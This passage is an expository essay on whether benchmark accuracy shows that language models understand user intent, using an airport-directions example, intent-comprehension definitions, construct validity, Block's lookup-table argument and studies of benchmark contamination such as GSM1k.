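# Whether benchmark accuracy can reveal language models' understanding of user intent

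## Benchmarks, accuracy and user intent

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. To compare models, developers and buyers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are collections of test questions with known answers. A model's accuracy is the share of the questions it gets right. High accuracy is good evidence that the model can answer those questions as written. It is less clear whether it is also evidence that the model understands what its users want, since users rarely phrase their requests like test questions and a model can reach a right answer in more than one way.

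In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn that the word "understand" suggests a kind of agency that language models do not have. Researchers who try to measure understanding of intent can mostly avoid this problem by studying which responses a model gives to which requests. Knowing how a model produces a response helps with this.

### From a prompt to a response

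The text that a person submits is the prompt. The software usually puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see. The software then splits the whole text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A neural network, whose internal settings were fixed during training, turns these numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

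Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a network continuing "So long and thanks for". In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would give "all" every time, and its text tends to be generic and repetitive. The usual alternative is sampling, in which the software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. Pure sampling produces a strange sentence now and then, because a real vocabulary contains many unsuitable tokens that are each very improbable but together have enough probability to be drawn occasionally.

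Temperature is a setting that moves the model between these two extremes. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. If $u_w$ is the score of token $w$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, then

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{u_v/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay as they were. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and so favours the leading token, while a higher one flattens the distribution. For the four tokens above, Jurafsky and Martin give these values:

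| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which in principle should always give the same response to the same prompt. In practice the response may vary, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. One reason is that companies process many users' requests together in batches, which can alter the output.

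The same reasoning extends from single tokens to whole responses. The probability of a response $a$ to a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(a \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(a_t \mid p, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

In the toy example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a probability of about 0.34. A model's response distribution for a prompt is the full set of such probabilities, covering every reply it might write. A user who sends the prompt once sees one sample from that distribution.

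### What a benchmark score consists of

A fixed benchmark consists of test items whose wording does not change, a reference answer for each item, and a scoring rule. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a long-used example, contains 15,908 questions in 57 areas such as medicine, law and computer science. One of its programming questions gives the Python statement "a" + "ab" and four possible outputs: (A) Error, (B) aab, (C) ab and (D) a ab. The reference answer is B. Although the benchmark's name includes "understanding", the test directly records how often the model prefers the right option.

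There is more than one way to find out which option a model prefers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a common procedure in which the model writes nothing at all. For a prompt $x$ and possible answers $a_1, \ldots, a_k$, the evaluator computes the probability of each answer as a continuation of the prompt and takes the highest:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a_i} \log P(a_i \mid x)$$

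(The logarithm does not change which answer scores highest. It turns a product of many small numbers into a sum, which is easier to compute.) The evaluator must also choose the $a_i$. As *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains, they can be the texts of the answers, which the model scores one at a time without seeing the alternatives, or the letters A to D, if the prompt lists all the options. Scoring the texts favors short answers because every extra token lowers the total, so evaluators often adjust for length.

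The other approach is to let the model respond and compare its response with the reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, notes that this is standard for models that have learned to follow instructions, whereas scoring by probability is more common for models that have only learned to continue text. When the answer is a letter or a number, the comparison can be literal. For example, a model asked for 457 plus 3 is right if it answers "460".

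Free-form answers need a looser scoring rule. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "the FBI" when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". The answer is correct, but a program that compares the text character by character will mark it wrong. Evaluators now often use a second language model to make the comparison. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes a version in which the tested model sees the question without any options and writes its own answer, and the second model decides whether that answer matches the reference. For tasks with no single right answer, such as translating a paragraph or giving advice, the second model works from a rubric, a written list of what a good response must contain, and the evaluator should check a sample of its judgments against human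 ones.

Whatever the rule, the last step is an average. If $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, then over $n$ items

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

This discards a lot of information. When answers are scored by probability, a model that raises the right option from 5% to 35% gains nothing if another option has 40%. When answers are sampled, $s_i$ depends partly on chance, so the International Network recommends several attempts at each item; $s_i$ is then the fraction of attempts that succeed. But the average still hides how the successes are spread across items, which a person who depends on the model would notice quickly. A model that always gets the same 90 items out of 100 right and always fails the other ten has the same average score, 90%, as a model that gets each of the 100 right nine times in ten.

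*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular items in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. People who quote a score usually care about generalized accuracy, but estimates of it are more uncertain because the test items are only a sample. Someone also has to decide how far "similar questions" should include rewordings of the same question, and a single accuracy figure does not show what they decided.

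Accuracy is still a useful measure because the test items and scoring rule stay the same, so different people can test different models at different times and compare the results. Jurafsky and Martin call question-answering accuracy a useful proxy for a model's factual knowledge or ability to reason, provided that the test questions were not in its training data. Understanding what a user wants is different from both, and describing it requires separate terms.

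### One intent, several articulations

User intent is what a person wants from the model, as distinct from the words they use to ask for it. Each wording is an articulation of that intent. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, give the example of a frustrated traveller at an airport who wants the fastest route to Terminal B. The traveller might ask whether there is a faster way to get there, mention a flight to catch and ask for the quickest route, or just say, "Terminal B is so far—any shortcuts?" Taken literally, the last is barely a question about routes, but someone at an information desk would know how to answer it.

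Their fourth wording, "How do I get to the gate for flight 718?", mentions neither Terminal B nor speed. It expresses the same intent as the others only if flight 718 leaves from Terminal B and the traveller is in a hurry. So whether two prompts share an intent can depend on facts outside the text, and somebody has to judge it. It is safe enough to treat the first three wordings as sharing an intent.

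An evaluator also has to judge which responses are equivalent. "Take the shuttle train" and "The train is quickest" are different strings, but the traveller will do the same thing after reading either. Kunievsky and Evans say that a model understands an intent, roughly, if its responses stay the same when only the wording of the request changes, and change when its purpose does. They let the evaluator treat answers like these two as the same, because otherwise harmless differences in phrasing would count against the model.

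### Two models with the same score

Suppose an airport has a shuttle train that reaches Terminal B in four minutes and an indoor walkway that takes fifteen. A benchmark has 100 questions about the airport, each worded in only one way. One question is "What is the fastest way to Terminal B?", and its reference answer is "the shuttle train". Two models each score 90% on the benchmark.

The first model, the tracker, infers from the prompt where the person wants to go and that they want to get there quickly, then picks the route that fits. Its ten errors come from gaps in its knowledge of the airport; for example, it may have the wrong floor for the lost-property office. The second model, the matcher, compares the prompt with wordings that were common in its training data and gives the answer that usually went with them. It answers "shuttle train" to "Fastest way to Terminal B" because the two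 phrases usually appeared together. Its ten errors fall on items with unfamiliar wording. The two models could even get the same 90 items right, in which case the benchmark answers would not tell them apart, but testing them on more prompts would.

A useful prompt keeps the intent and changes the words, such as "Terminal B is so far, any shortcuts?" The tracker again recommends the train. The matcher's examples of "shortcuts" come mostly from questions about keyboards, and it may reply with a key combination or simply state how far away Terminal B is. This prompt won't always expose a matcher, because one with enough airport questions among its examples will have this wording and will pass. A tester therefore needs several rewordings, some of them unusual.

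The other useful prompt, "What is the fastest way to Terminal B on foot?", changes the intent by adding only "on foot" to the original item. The tracker switches to the walkway, but the matcher still recommends the train because it relies on word overlap.

A tester needs both prompts that reword the user's request and prompts that change it. A program that always replied "take the shuttle train" would answer every rewording of the original question consistently, and only the question about walking would show that it did not respond to a change in intent. A program that gave a new answer to every new wording would change its reply for the walking question, but the question about shortcuts would show that it also did so when the intent stayed the same.

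Because replies are sampled, they can differ even when the wording has no effect. If the tracker recommends the train with a probability of 0.9 under either wording of the original request, and a tester tries each wording once, the two recommendations will differ in 18% of cases ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$). The tester therefore has to compare response distributions, which in practice requires asking many times. In twenty attempts at each wording, the tracker would recommend the train about 18 times under each. The matcher might recommend it 18 times under the familiar wording and 7 times under the other, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

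A real model may be a mix of both kinds. It may track intent well in common situations but rely on familiar wordings in rare ones, so it is more useful to ask how much it does each, and in which situations.

The difference matters in practice because people choose models partly by their scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that benchmark testing informs decisions about buying and installing AI systems, and that it is particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Its expected readers include procurement specialists and business managers, who may see little besides the score. An airport choosing an assistant for its help desk would see that the tracker and the matcher both scored 90%.

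Passengers would not find the systems equally good. They type in a hurry, misspell things and write in their second or third language. The matcher can give different directions to two people who need the same ones, because they worded their questions differently. Kunievsky and Evans treat this as a question of fairness as well as reliability, since phrasing often varies with dialect or education. The matcher can also give the same answer to people who need different things, which may be harder to spot. For example, a passenger who cannot bear crowded trains asks for the fastest way on foot and gets confident directions to the train. The benchmark would have marked those directions correct for a similar question.

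## Whether a correct answer shows that the request was understood

The airport could not tell its two candidates apart because a benchmark records only whether each answer is right, not how the answer depends on the request. Kunievsky and Evans define understanding in terms of that dependence, and the exact form of their definition affects how several odd cases are judged.

### A definition in terms of responses

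Let $\tau(p)$ be the intent behind a prompt $p$, and let $\pi(\cdot \mid p)$ be the model's response distribution for that prompt. A model has intent comprehension if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts $p_i$ and $p_j$:

$$\text{Consistency: if } \tau(p_i) = \tau(p_j), \text{ then } \pi(\cdot \mid p_i) = \pi(\cdot \mid p_j)$$

$$\text{Sensitivity: if } \tau(p_i) \neq \tau(p_j), \text{ then } \pi(\cdot \mid p_i) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid p_j)$$

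Probably no real model meets this standard exactly, since even changing "what's" to "what is" will shift some probabilities slightly. Kunievsky and Evans therefore relax it. An evaluator decides which prompts share an intent, and a function $V$ gives each reply a value, such as the route it recommends, so that only differences in value count. The distributions of values for two prompts may differ by up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if the prompts share an intent, and must differ by more than $\varepsilon$ if they don't.

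Applying this requires a measure of distance between distributions, such as total variation distance. For a choice between two routes, that is the difference in the probability of recommending one of them. Suppose the tracker always recommends either the train or the walkway. It recommends the train with a probability of 0.90 under one wording, 0.87 under another, and 0.04 when the passenger asks for a route on foot. With a tolerance of 0.05, the tracker passes, because the first two wordings are 0.03 apart and the walking request is at least 0.83 from either of them.

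The definition doesn't require correct answers, though it does exclude the program that always recommends the train, which fails on sensitivity. A model that is consistently out of date is a less clear case. Kunievsky and Evans imagine one trained only on economic data from 2020, which gives the same outdated answer about 2023 however the user words the question. They take this as a sign that the model is responding to the user's intent, because the error lies in its information about the economy. That seems partly right, but a model that gives the 2020 inflation rate both to people who ask about 2020 and to people who ask about 2023 has ignored a change in intent, so it fails on sensitivity. To pass, it would have to treat the two years differently, perhaps by projecting the 2020 trend forward.

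A model that consistently swaps two answers is harder to accept. Suppose it always recommends the walkway to passengers who want the fastest route, and the train to passengers who want the fastest route on foot. Because it does this under every wording, it meets both conditions while getting both questions wrong every time. Any one-to-one relabelling of a good model's replies also meets the conditions, because they compare response distributions only with each other. In a sense the swapped model detects what each passenger wants, since anyone who knew about the swap could work out the request from the reply. But few passengers would say it had understood them. The definition captures the ability to tell intents apart, which is only part of understanding a request.

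Different questions can also have the same answer. In one of Kunievsky and Evans's examples, a user asks "Will a fair coin land heads or tails?" and wants 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Another user has drawn a number between −1 and 1 and wants 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. A good model should answer 1 about half the time in both cases. If these counted as different intents, the sensitivity condition would penalise the model for answering correctly. The paper avoids this by treating intent as what the user wants the model to say, so the two prompts share an intent.

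This leaves out part of what intent ordinarily means, since the two users want to know different things and a follow-up question of "why?" would reveal the difference. Kunievsky and Evans add that prompts share an intent whenever the model reliably responds to them with the same distribution of outputs. Taken literally, that would be circular, because a model's own behaviour would define the intents in its test and no model could fail. The test is informative only if someone other than the model decides what the user wants, as the evaluator does in the relaxed version.

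Finally, a model can sometimes learn something useful about the user from their wording. Kunievsky and Evans mostly treat style as a source of error: tone and word choice vary with a writer's personality or mood, and a model trained on human text may learn to respond to these instead of the request. But a passenger who writes in halting English may appreciate short sentences, and a helpful person at the desk would notice this. An assistant that adapted in the same way would violate strict consistency. The relaxed definition allows it, provided that $V$ records only the route. It does not settle cases where the substance should change, such as a question about a drug dose asked once in a nurse's jargon and once in a parent's plain words. The result then depends on whether the evaluator counts the two versions as one intent or two.

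### Recognising an intention

Grice (1957) proposed in *Meaning* that a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". He compares two ways of informing Mr X that his wife is too familiar with another man. A photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, but a drawing would do so only if he realised that someone was trying to tell him something and not just doodling. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but only the wave depends on the driver recognising what the policeman wants.

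For Grice, this recognition must be the audience's reason for responding, not merely a cause of the response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains that, on this account, an attempt to communicate succeeds if and only if the audience recognises the intention. Grice's account concerns how an utterance leads to a response, while Kunievsky and Evans's definition concerns only which responses go with which utterances. The matcher is like the car that stops because someone is standing in the road, since the words "fastest" and "Terminal B" cause it to answer "train" without its recognising the passenger's purpose.

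If a policeman signals a car to stop and it stops, that alone doesn't show that the driver understood the signal. An observer could test this by having the policeman wave the car on, because a driver who understands will then drive on. Pairs of prompts with different intents can test a language model in the same way, by showing whether its answers change to match the intent.

Benchmarks raise a further difficulty that resembles a well-known objection to Grice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who tells a teacher that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815. The student clearly means it but does not intend to make the teacher believe it, because the teacher already does. Benchmark items are also exam questions. An evaluator who submits "What is the fastest way to Terminal B?" has no flight to catch and already has the reference answer, and wants to see what the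 model will say. The score therefore concerns the intent that a real passenger would have had if they had typed those words, and applying it to real passengers requires an argument.

### The argument from a score to understanding

Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The model scored well on the benchmark.
2. The items represent what users ask for.
3. No route other than understanding leads to the right answers.
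4. So the model understands what its users want.

Psychologists have a long history with arguments of this kind, because they also test for things that they cannot observe directly. They call the central problem construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. With a team of 29 experts, they reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024, and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. (The reviewers' own judgments were not perfectly reliable. On a sample of 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

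The premise that the model scored well is uncertain because the score comes from a sample of questions. If a model gets 90 out of 100 right, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so another model with 87% may be just as good. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The score can also reflect irrelevant skills. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured output format, so a model could lose a mark for a misplaced bracket on a question it had understood. These problems are fairly easy to address with more items, error bars and retries after formatting errors, which makes this premise the safest of the three.

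It is doubtful that benchmark items represent what users ask for. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Another 27.0% relied partly on datasets that were easy to obtain, and 12.3% relied on them entirely. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Examiners also try hard to make each question unambiguous, which users in a hurry do not. Exams rarely repeat a question in different words, so benchmarks drawn from them leave out the variation needed to test whether a model tracks intent.

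A defender of benchmarks can reply that this is only a reason to sample better, by drawing items at random from real requests and leaving the typing errors in. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues criticize benchmarks in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), but they accept that a model with 95% accuracy on a random sample of questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. That prediction is useful, and for some purposes it is all a buyer needs.

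But a buyer usually wants to draw a larger conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a chain of inferences from a score to a decision, which goes from the test items to new ones, from the model to a product built on it, and from the product's output to what people do with it. Reynolds quotes the measurement theorist Michael Kane's principle that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another, and adds that even strong parts may fail to connect, because two studies can share a label such as "legal reasoning" while measuring different things. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (false or invented output) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. In the airport example, the benchmark might test the model by itself,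 while passengers would use it with a system prompt and a connection to the airport's maps.

The argument depends most on the premise that a model can't reach the correct answers without understanding the requests. Reynolds explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word for things that people examine before a certain future date and find green, or examine later and find blue. The evidence fits both descriptions, although they imply different colours for emeralds examined after that date. In the same way, a model's correct answers may fit both "understands passengers' requests" and "recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources". More correct answers to the same kind of question will also fit both.

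People can pass an exam without understanding too, so it is reasonable to ask why anyone trusts exams at all. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that they work because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will expose the mistake. In symbols, let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people can have. A good exam is a set of questions $S$ such that

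$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

This means that a person who answers everything in $S$ correctly must have the right interpretation. The same is true of language models if their set of possible interpretations, $\mathcal{F}_l$, is the same as people's, $\mathcal{F}_h$, or at least includes no misunderstandings that people lack. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model may answer everything in $S$ correctly and still have the concept wrong.

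Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example of it and 40% of those that required editing one. Those models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the results show that a test that is good evidence of understanding in people can be poor evidence of it in a machine.

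The defender can reply with evidence from more than one benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). For intent, models that score high on the original questions should also do well on rewordings, and the scores should not simply track how many facts each model has stored.

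What such checks can show depends on what it means to measure an ability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, favours the view that an ability such as reasoning gets its meaning from a network of relations to tasks and other abilities. On this view, evidence from related tests can support a claim of understanding. The psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter causal account requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks researchers cannot yet defend such a claim for language models.

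On either view, one accuracy figure is not enough to show that a model understood the requests. Nobody can show that understanding is the only way to reach a correct answer, so anyone who infers understanding from accuracy would do better to argue that the other ways are improbable. Correct answers would then be stronger or weaker evidence of understanding, depending on how improbable those other ways are.

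### How much evidence a correct answer provides

Suppose that a model is either a comprehending model or a shortcut model, and that an evaluator wants to find out which. On the fixed items, a comprehending model is right 95% of the time and a shortcut model 93% of the time. On reworded items, the comprehending model passes 90% and the shortcut model only 45%. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

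The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the result is if the model comprehends, divided by how probable it is if the model uses shortcuts. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. One correct answer to a fixed item gives $0.95/0.93 \approx 1.02$, which is hardly any evidence, while one pass on a reworded item gives $0.90/0.45 = 2$. The number of correct fixed items that would provide as much evidence as that single pass is

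$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(0.95/0.93)} \approx 32.6$$

or about 33. Wrong answers count as well, and they count in favour of the shortcut model. A wrong answer to a fixed item multiplies the odds by $0.05/0.07 \approx 0.71$.

| Result | Odds of comprehension multiplied by |
|---|---|
| One fixed item correct | 1.02 |
| 33 fixed items correct, none wrong | 2.0 |
| 95 of 100 fixed items correct | 1.4 |
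| One reworded item passed | 2.0 |
| 9 of 10 reworded items passed | 93 |

A score of 95 out of 100 barely changes the odds that the model understands the requests, even though the evaluator would expect that score from a model that does. The calculation treats the items as independent once the type of model is known, so the ten reworded items should come from ten different questions.

A big enough benchmark can make up for items that each provide little evidence. With 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the odds that the model understands the requests rise by a factor of about 30. But this assumes the evaluator is right that shortcut models reach 93%. If they reach 95%, the same as models that understand, the benchmark provides no evidence, however long it is. A wrong estimate matters much less with the reworded items, because even a shortcut model that passed 60% of them would be far below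 the 90% expected of a model that understands.

### Why a perfect score explains nothing

The problem is most severe when a model gets everything right. If the evaluator records 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $q$ is the probability that an answer is correct, the variance of these marks is $q(1-q)$, which is zero when $q = 1$. To find the cause of a model's errors, an evaluator compares its failures with its successes, and here there are no failures. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that their own method, which divides the variation in responses between intent and wording, has no variation to divide if the evaluator applies it to the marks of a model that is always correct. The evaluator cannot use those marks to distinguish a model that matches patterns from one that responds to intent. A similar problem arises on Borsboom's account. If every model scores 100%, there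 are no differences in scores that differences in understanding could have caused.

Answers that are all marked correct can still differ from one another. Suppose an evaluator tries several wordings of each of several requests, and the model gets them all right. Its answers must have stayed the same when only the wording changed, and must have changed whenever a new purpose called for a different answer. For those prompts, it has met the definition of intent comprehension. An ordinary benchmark has only one wording for each request, so purpose and wording always change together. Even a complete list of the model's answers will not show whether it was following the purpose or the wording.

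### The case for accuracy

Accuracy still has to be measured. The model that swaps its answers passes any test of consistency and sensitivity while sending every passenger the wrong way, and only checking the answers reveals the error. Kunievsky and Evans offer their measure as a complement to accuracy.

There is also a respectable theory on which accuracy is close to being what understanding consists of. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a domain by a set of questions, and says roughly that to understand the domain is to be able to answer them satisfactorily. Nobody can ask all the questions, so the paper proposes drawing a random sample and using concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. A standard example is Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate accuracy to within $t$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough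 to ask

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

questions. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 questions, however large the domain is.

If a benchmark samples from a domain that includes every purpose passengers have and every wording they use, high accuracy is strong evidence that the model usually gives passengers what they want. Much of the objection to accuracy is therefore an objection to the choice of benchmark questions. A high average can still hide a group that the model serves badly. If 3% of passengers write in an unusual dialect and the model fails all of them, it can score 97%.

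*Understanding Understanding* also suggests that evaluators can ask fewer questions if they ask for explanations, because an answer with an explanation effectively answers many similar questions. Teachers often do this with students. But the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could define a concept and then fail to use it, so an evaluator should check that a model's explanations match what it does.

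Accuracy is most convincing when no one knew the answer beforehand. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 cannot supply the answer to 13 × 12. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of open problems in mathematics, some of them famous. The systems may have used known methods, but there were no existing solutions to recall, which rules out one rival explanation for these correct answers.

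It is less clear what such successes show about intent. A conjecture's wording settles exactly what would count as a proof, and even replacing "for every" with "for some" changes what has to be proved. A model that proves the right theorem has responded correctly to exact wording, which is good evidence of sensitivity to intent when the words state the intent completely.

A passenger who writes "Terminal B is so far, any shortcuts?" leaves most of their intent unstated. A model that can prove a hard theorem very likely has the ability to work out what this passenger wants, but proving the theorem does not test whether it reliably does so. Even in mathematics, a person who asks for a proof may want one that people can follow, and a program that checks each step for correctness does not test for that.

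### Block's lookup table

Some philosophers doubt that any amount of correct behaviour could show understanding. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could hold an hour's conversation without any intelligence. English has a finite number of words, so the number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Programmers list and store all those in which one party's remarks are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

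The machine, now known as Blockhead, would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Blockhead could also satisfy Kunievsky and Evans's definition if its programmers stored suitable replies to every wording of a request. Anyone who agrees with Block must therefore treat the definition as a test of behaviour that a system can pass without understanding.

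One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers an estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences each, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. One could amend that claim to say that intelligence means producing sensible replies without such an explosion in the resources required. But Block notes that this sets a condition on how the machine works inside, so it no longer judges intelligence by behaviour alone.

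*Understanding AI* (2024) accepts McDermott's argument that such a lookup table is at best a logical possibility, but also holds that behavioural tests can never completely rule out a system without understanding. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper whose title states the opposing view, "There can be no Turing-Test-passing memorizing machines". For practical purposes, the defenders of behavioural tests have the stronger case. An airport does not need logical certainty, and if no physical machine could get through a long, open conversation by looking up replies, then a machine that gets through one must be producing its replies in some other way.

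This defence depends on the vast number of possible conversations, so it does not extend to fixed benchmarks. A table that answered every question in MMLU would need only 15,908 entries. A behavioural test is therefore much stronger evidence of understanding if the developers could not have listed its prompts in advance.

Another reply to Block, made in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. One of Block's own examples can be used to support this reply. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but only because he copies each one's moves against the other. Block uses the case to show that performance can mislead us about intelligence. But an organiser who suspected Jones could test him by sending one grandmaster home and watching what Jones did next.

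The remaining option is to look inside the model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats Blockhead as the null hypothesis and concludes that rejecting it depends on studying how models learn and what happens inside them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such research, known as mechanistic interpretability, has made the Blockhead picture "increasingly untenable". Freiesleben is more cautious, because the mechanisms found so far mostly concern narrow topics such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

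These assessments are compatible. Evidence that a model has a real mechanism for addition is a good reason to think it is not just a lookup table, but that evidence does not show how the model handles a vague request for directions, where it might still rely on familiar words.

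## Memorised answers and shortcut cues

A correct answer is weak evidence of understanding if a model could easily have reached it without working out what the request was for. Models commonly do this in four ways, each of which leaves traces that an evaluator can look for.

### Four ways around the request

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen when someone posts the airport benchmark online with its answers and a developer collects that page while gathering training data from the web. Training makes a model more likely to produce text in the training data, especially text that appears there repeatedly. "The shuttle train" may therefore become the most probable reply to "What is the fastest way to Terminal B?" even if the model could not have worked it out. A model that has memorised a test item word for word can often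 complete it from a fragment. It may also recommend the train even when the prompt adds that the train is out of service.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses "memorisation" only for near-exact reproduction and warns against applying the term to every correct recall. Some questions, such as those asking for the definition of an unfamiliar term, can only test recall, because nobody can work out the definition from the term alone.

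A model can also answer a question by recalling a near-copy. The training data may lack the question about Terminal B but contain the same question about Terminal C, or the same arithmetic problem with different numbers. Near-copies arise when people adapt old exam questions or when developers write training problems in the style of a benchmark. A search for the exact question won't find them, but the model's accuracy falls as questions move away from the familiar pattern.

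Multiple-choice tests add shortcut cues, which are features of an item that predict the reference answer even for someone who does not understand the item. These cues often come from how people write the wrong options. A writer may word the right answer carefully and then quickly add three vague alternatives, so that the longest option is usually right. If an evaluator hides the question and the model still beats random guessing, the options contain cues.

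A model can give the habitual answer to a familiar type of question. School arithmetic problems usually need every number they mention, so a model can learn to use them all and then make a mistake when a problem includes an irrelevant number. It gives the answer that would be correct for the usual version of the question, as when a model gives the well-known solution to a riddle that someone has altered.

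### Writing the test again

The most direct check for recall is to write a new test of equal difficulty and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). For the new test, called GSM1k, people wrote 1,205 problems without using language models. They worked from examples of GSM8K problems and matched the number of solution steps.

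If scores fall on a new test, it may simply be harder, so Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two in several ways. They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four old and one new, and asked them to find the new one. People succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones. Two models whose training data all came from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both tests. (Both solve few problems of this kind, so a difference would be hard to see.)

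Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

To find out whether recall explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the old test. For a problem with $c$ characters and tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, they computed

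$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $x_i$. A high value suggests that the model has seen the text, although it can also mean that the text is easy to predict. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36, so memorisation is probably part of the explanation.

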